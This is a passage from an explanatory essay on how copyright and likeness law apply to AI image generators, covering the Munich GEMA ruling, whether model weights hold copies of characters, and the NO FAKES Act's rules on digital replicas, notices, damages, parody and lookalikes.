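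The licensee could strengthen its case by giving the same prompt to a similar model trained without pictures of Ultraman. If that model also drew Ultraman, the first model's output would not prove much about the disputed training pictures.

Even with this evidence, the Munich court's reasoning could support either result. LG München I considered it enough that a model can produce text in which the lyrics are recognisable, and asked whether creative elements of the original reappear. By that test, a model that draws Ultraman correctly in ten new poses arguably contains him. But the court also distinguished memorisation, in which a model takes over training data completely, from extracting information. A model could draw him in new poses without having taken over any training picture. The court didn't need to resolve this tension in GEMA, because the chatbot's answers repeated the words of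 the original.

None of these copyright arguments would protect Tom Hanks's face.

### What to do with the weights

The table shows what different controls would achieve for a character under each view of the weights.

| Control | If the weights are a copy | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts or outputs | Prevents new pictures, but the copy in the model remains | May be enough |
| Erasure | Helps if nobody can recover the character | Another way to prevent pictures |
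| Retraining without the character | Removes the copy if the new model can't draw him | Usually unnecessary |
| Licence | Has to cover the model as well as its outputs | Has to cover the outputs |

Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court* suggests that developers may need filters as well as licences or retraining. The judges clearly thought retraining was feasible, since they refused OpenAI a six-month grace period on the grounds that GEMA had warned it a year earlier and OpenAI itself said training a new model takes six months. Retraining may not be enough for characters, as CommonCanvas showed.

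The Munich ruling sets a stricter test for erasure than most experiments do. The court said that a reproduction exists even if making it perceptible requires full access to the model's parameters. A developer would therefore have to show that the character is gone from the weights, not just that the model no longer draws him when given his name. A court might find that the copy remains even after TEA, the method that best resisted attackers in the celebrity experiments, because TEA changes only the text encoder and not the part of the model that draws faces.

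A company could also try to store the model outside Germany and filter what German users see. The order against OpenAI covers storage on German servers, according to Hogan Lovells. But in the Suno ruling, the court found that offering the model to the public was a separate infringement, so moving the servers might not be enough.

The difference is greatest for open-weight models, because their users can remove any filter. If the London ruling stands, Stability can let people in Britain download Stable Diffusion without distributing infringing copies, even if they later use it to make infringing pictures. If a German court extended the Munich reasoning to characters, the download itself could be an infringement, even if nobody ever prompted the model.

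## The NO FAKES Act and other laws on likeness

American law protects the likeness of a real person such as Tom Hanks mainly through state rights of publicity, so whether a model's weights contain a copy doesn't matter for him, though it does for a character such as Ultraman. In July 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office called the state laws inadequate and inconsistent and recommended a federal law on digital replicas, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*.

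The main attempt to pass one is the NO FAKES Act. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, by a voice vote according to Donaldson (2026). Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that some of the senators who let it through had doubts, with Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raising free speech concerns and Democrat Alex Padilla pointing to the obligations it places on platforms.

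On 30 September, the NO FAKES Act's Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) says he asked whether the bill would cover the AI-generated pictures that President Trump shares, or satire from sites like The Onion. The Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, replied that no AI bill was closer to being ready. The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will expire with the current Congress if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

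### What the right covers and how long it lasts

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the version of the bill that the committee partly rewrote, defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The person must not have given the performance, or someone must have changed its fundamental character. This definition excludes a cartoon of Hanks because it isn't realistic enough, and footage of an impersonator because it isn't computer-generated.

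Everyone would have the right to authorise replicas of themselves, famous or not. They could not sell this right during their lifetime, and creditors could not seize it in a bankruptcy. They could license it, within limits:

- A licence from a living adult lasts at most ten years. It must be in writing and signed, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- A licence for a child lasts at most five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval.
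- Neither set of rules applies if a union agreement on digital replicas governs the licence.

A film that contains a licensed replica can stay in circulation after the licence ends, as long as the use fits its terms.

The right passes to heirs for ten years after death. They can renew it for five years at a time if they show that they used the likeness publicly in the two years before it would expire. It ends no later than 70 years after death. The committee made renewal much easier by letting heirs meet the public-use requirement if any recording or film in which the person is recognisable is commercially available. The heirs of almost any film star could therefore keep the right for the full 70 years by filing for each renewal, without making anything new.

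The bill also covers people who have already died. Martin Luther King Jr., whose family objected to Sora's videos of him, died in 1968, so his estate could hold the right until 2038, 70 years after his death. For anyone who died at least ten years before the law passes, the heirs would have to register within 90 days after it takes effect and show public use in the two years before it passed. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, falls into this group.

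The Copyright Office would publish a directory of these registrations. A company could load it into a prompt filter, which would be more orderly than waiting for estates to complain, as OpenAI did. But registration would be voluntary for the first ten years after death, and the directory would not list living people.

### When the maker of a tool is liable

Two kinds of activity lead to liability. One is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The other is distributing a product or service that

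1. is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people,
2. has only limited commercial use apart from that, or
3. is marketed for that purpose.

A general image generator does none of these, and the bill states that merely offering such a tool doesn't make a company liable for replicas that others publish. An add-on model trained to draw Hanks, like the Ultraman add-ons in Hangzhou, could easily fall under the first item. An app that undresses whoever appears in an uploaded photograph is harder to classify, because each user has a particular person in mind but the developer didn't.

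The bill therefore gives companies like Midjourney little reason to erase faces from a model or to filter prompts. A company that publishes its users' pictures faces a greater risk of liability. Sora showed clips in a public feed, and Grok posted edited photographs on X, so the companies behind them were arguably making replicas available themselves. Even then, a platform that hosts users' material can be liable only if it has received a notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. Nearly everyone else can be liable only if they know that the replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out.

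### Notice, removal and copies

A person who finds a replica of themselves sends the platform a signed notice that identifies them and the video. They must also state that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform must then remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", but there is no fixed deadline.

Video platforms such as YouTube must also remove copies that users upload later, if the copies match the removed video's "digital fingerprint". The bill defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific that a false match with other material is effectively impossible. As with Content ID, this is much easier than recognising a face. A typical cryptographic hash turns a file into 256 bits. If there are ten billion unrelated files, the probability that any of them shares the removed file's hash is about

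$$10^{10} \times 2^{-256} \approx 9 \times 10^{-68}.$$

A face matcher with a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 10,000 false matches in ten billion comparisons with a single template.

A hash this precise changes completely when someone crops the video by one pixel. Platforms may choose a more tolerant method, but the more alterations it tolerates, the harder it is to guarantee that it never confuses two videos. No fingerprint helps if someone runs the same prompt again, because the generator produces a new clip that shows the same face but matches no earlier fingerprint. The person depicted then has to send another notice.

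Apart from this matching, the bill doesn't require platforms to monitor uploads. It also provides that using a detection tool voluntarily doesn't in itself prove that a platform knew about a violation. Without that clause, a system like YouTube's likeness detection could create a legal risk for the company running it.

### Damages

People who win a lawsuit can claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum if that is higher.

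| Who made the replica available | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
| Another company | $25,000 per work |

Courts can add punitive damages for wilful violations. Platforms also lose the protection of Section 230, the American law that generally shields them from liability for what users post. That law makes an exception for intellectual property, and the bill classifies the new right as intellectual property.

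These sums encourage platforms to remove videos when in doubt. Suppose a platform thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a court would find a disputed sketch unlawful. Leaving it online has an expected cost of 0.02 × $25,000 = $500 before legal fees, and few videos earn a platform that much. The bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful video.

One clause softens this by limiting a registered platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably but wrongly believes that a video is not a digital replica. The clause would cover a platform that leaves a video online because it thinks the man in it is a lookalike, but not one that recognises a replica of Hanks and leaves it up as satire.

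### Supporters and critics

The main problem, the bill's supporters say, is that ordinary people have no quick way to get a fake removed. The country singer Martina McBride told senators that the bill would let people do this without going to court and would not affect news, parodies or criticism, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025). Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reports on an open letter from members of the actors' union. The record industry also supports the bill, and RIAA (2026), in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, says the White House backs it in its legislative framework for AI.

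The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that the 2025 version of the bill would make platforms remove speech based on an accusation, push them to use filters that can't recognise lawful uses, threaten the makers of general-purpose tools, and let people unmask anonymous critics.

The 2026 text addresses some of this. Its protection for general tools is fairly clear, and its fingerprint rule doesn't require a filter that searches for faces. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, also describes a new procedure for uploaders to object to a removal. People who send false notices risk a $25,000 penalty for each one, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing falsehood. American copyright law sets no fixed penalty for false notices.

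But an objection is much harder to file than a notice. The uploader needs a signature witnessed in person by a notary, must give an address and accept the jurisdiction of an American court, and risks the same $25,000. The platform passes all this on to the complainant and can then choose whether to restore the video. It must wait at least 14 days to do so, and can't restore the video if the complainant sues.

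EFF's concern about anonymity also still applies. Someone who has sent a notice can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the uploader. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, and no judge first considers whether the video was parody. An anonymous satirist could therefore lose their anonymity over a lawful video.

### Parody, documentaries and two kinds of lookalike

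A sketch in which a realistic Hanks advertises a dental plan that replaces teeth with chocolates would be lawful, as McBride says, because the bill exempts replicas used for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. But if Hanks's agent complained, the sketch would probably be offline for two weeks or more, which is what worries EFF. A clip without an obvious joke would be less certain to qualify, because the exemption covers only "bona fide" satire consistent with the public interest. It never covers sexually explicit replicas, even satirical ones.

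Documentaries have their own exception, which allows some fictionalisation but not a false impression that the material is authentic. *Roadrunner*, a 2021 film about the chef Anthony Bourdain, used a generated voice for a few lines he had written but had never been recorded saying. The film didn't tell viewers which lines these were. A new film that did the same would probably fall outside the exception, while one that identified the lines in an on-screen caption would have a good case. Elsewhere in the bill, labelling a video as AI-generated is explicitly no defence. If somebody reposted the captioned scene without its caption, the exception might no longer apply, even though the pictures and voice would be unchanged.

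The bill does not cover an advertiser who hires and films a human lookalike of Hanks. Courts would decide that case under the older American rulings on lookalikes. If the advertiser then used software to make the lookalike's nose and voice more like Hanks's, the result might count as a digital replica, depending on how much of it the computer had generated.

The bill is less clear about people who merely resemble a star. Suppose a plumber who looks like Hanks uses AI to dub his repair videos into Spanish, and the program redraws his mouth and imitates his voice. Viewers might readily identify the result as Hanks. The committee added an exemption for coincidental resemblance, but it applies only if the person resembled has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value, so it wouldn't cover a resemblance to Hanks. The plumber would have to argue that the video is a replica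 of himself, which he authorised, and the bill doesn't explain how a court should decide which of two lookalikes a replica depicts.

The exemption works better for invented faces. If an AI-generated person in a furniture catalogue happens to look like an unknown dentist, the company isn't liable. The dentist could still argue that the resemblance was no coincidence if her photographs were in the training data, but she would have trouble proving they were without access to that data.

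### Three rulings on imitators, and what a filter would need to know

In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York court ruled against Dior and also considered the rights of the lookalike, a secretary called Barbara Reynolds. It said she could use her own face as she liked, but not to pass herself off commercially as Jacqueline Onassis.

A year later a federal court in New York decided *Allen v. National Video*. A chain of video shops had advertised with a lookalike of the director Woody Allen, posed as a customer with Allen's films on the counter. The judge relied on federal law against misleading advertising, because people might think Allen had endorsed the shops. She barred the lookalike only from advertisements likely to cause such confusion, and accepted that a sufficiently clear disclaimer could prevent it. The NO FAKES Act, by contrast, rejects disclaimers as a defence.

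*Midler v. Ford* (1988) extended protection to voices. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound like Midler's record. The agency had permission to use the song, but the Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California.

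A matcher could help with the first step in each of these cases, by noticing that the face or voice resembles the celebrity's. The rest depended on facts outside the picture or recording:

| Ruling | What made the use unlawful | Similar use that may be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| *Onassis* | The picture sold Dior's products by evoking her | Reynolds in a holiday photograph |
| *Allen* | Customers might think he endorsed the shops | The same lookalike with a clear disclaimer |
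| *Midler* | The agency deliberately imitated her to sell cars | The same singer at her own concert |

A filter that blocked every close match would have stopped all three advertisements, but it would also have blocked Reynolds's holiday photographs and the backing singer's concerts. The easiest of these facts to establish is whether a video is a paid advertisement, because the platform knows when someone has paid it to show one. It could apply a strict likeness filter only to paid advertisements and ask advertisers for proof of consent. This would catch many fake endorsements like the one of Hanks on YouTube and spare most lookalikes. It would miss endorsements posted as ordinary videos, and it would still block a lookalike who advertises his own plumbing business.

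A company that runs a generator can't apply this rule because it doesn't know where a clip will appear. A court can consider where the clip appeared, along with other evidence such as testimony about the phone call to Midler's agent.

### Whom other laws bind

Several laws and court orders already cover part of what the NO FAKES Act would cover. Most bind the person who publishes a replica or the platform that hosts it.

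| Law | Status | Generator | Person who publishes | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Bill, blocked by an objection on 30 September 2026 | Only tools aimed at particular people | Yes | After a notice |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Only if its main purpose is unauthorised likenesses | Yes | Possibly, if it knows |
| California's replica laws | In force since January 2025 | No specific duty | Yes, for replicas of the dead | No removal procedure |
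| New York's replica laws | In force since 2021, with later additions | No specific duty | Yes, for replicas of the dead | No removal procedure |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force; removal duty since May 2026 | Only if it publishes | Yes, under criminal law | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Denmark's likeness amendment | Government proposal of 2025 | No | Yes | After a notice, under EU rules |
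| Indian court orders | Mostly interim orders, case by case | If the order names it | Named and unknown defendants | If the order names it |

Tennessee's law protects a person's voice whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation, so it may apply to human imitators as well as software. Its rule on tools resembles the one in the NO FAKES Act and likewise does not cover general-purpose generators.

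California passed two laws on digital replicas in 2024. Under the first, a contract clause that lets a studio replace a living performer's work with a replica is unenforceable if it doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. The second requires the heirs' consent for replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings, with exceptions that include parody and documentaries. New York has a similar contract rule. In December 2025 it also strengthened heirs' rights and required advertisers to disclose performers who are entirely synthetic.

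The NO FAKES Act would override some state laws on replicas in expressive works such as films, but not those that existed on 2 January 2025. The Tennessee law and both Californian laws narrowly meet that cutoff. New York's additions date from December 2025, so the Act could override them where they apply to films, but not where they apply to advertisements. States could still pass new laws on sexual and election-related replicas.

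The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only one of these American laws with a fixed deadline for removal. Senator Cruz sponsored it, and the office of Representative Salazar, the NO FAKES Act's lead sponsor in the House, lists it among her achievements. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* described the bill in 2024. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI-generated ones, and requires social media companies to have a removal process. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

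A reviewer can usually recognise an intimate image without considering parody or celebrity, which makes a short deadline more workable. But the law defines these images narrowly, by nudity or sexual acts, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, or a fake of someone shoplifting. The law also lacks a counter-notice like the one in the NO FAKES Act for people whose lawful images a platform removes.

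Denmark's government proposed adding protection against realistic digital imitations to the country's copyright act. The protection would cover everyone, last for 50 years after death and exempt parody and satire. It would prohibit sharing an imitation without consent, but not making one and keeping it private.

Indian celebrities have gone to court individually to protect their identities. The Delhi High Court's 2023 order for the actor Anil Kapoor covered his name, voice, image and catchphrase "jhakaas", while acknowledging that satire and criticism can be lawful. In 2025 the same court ordered platforms to take down listed pages that misused the identity of the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan. Such orders can also bind unknown people who misuse a celebrity's identity later, which is quicker than suing each person. Each order identifies a specific name to filter and sometimes a list of addresses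 to block, but these orders protect only people who can afford to seek them.
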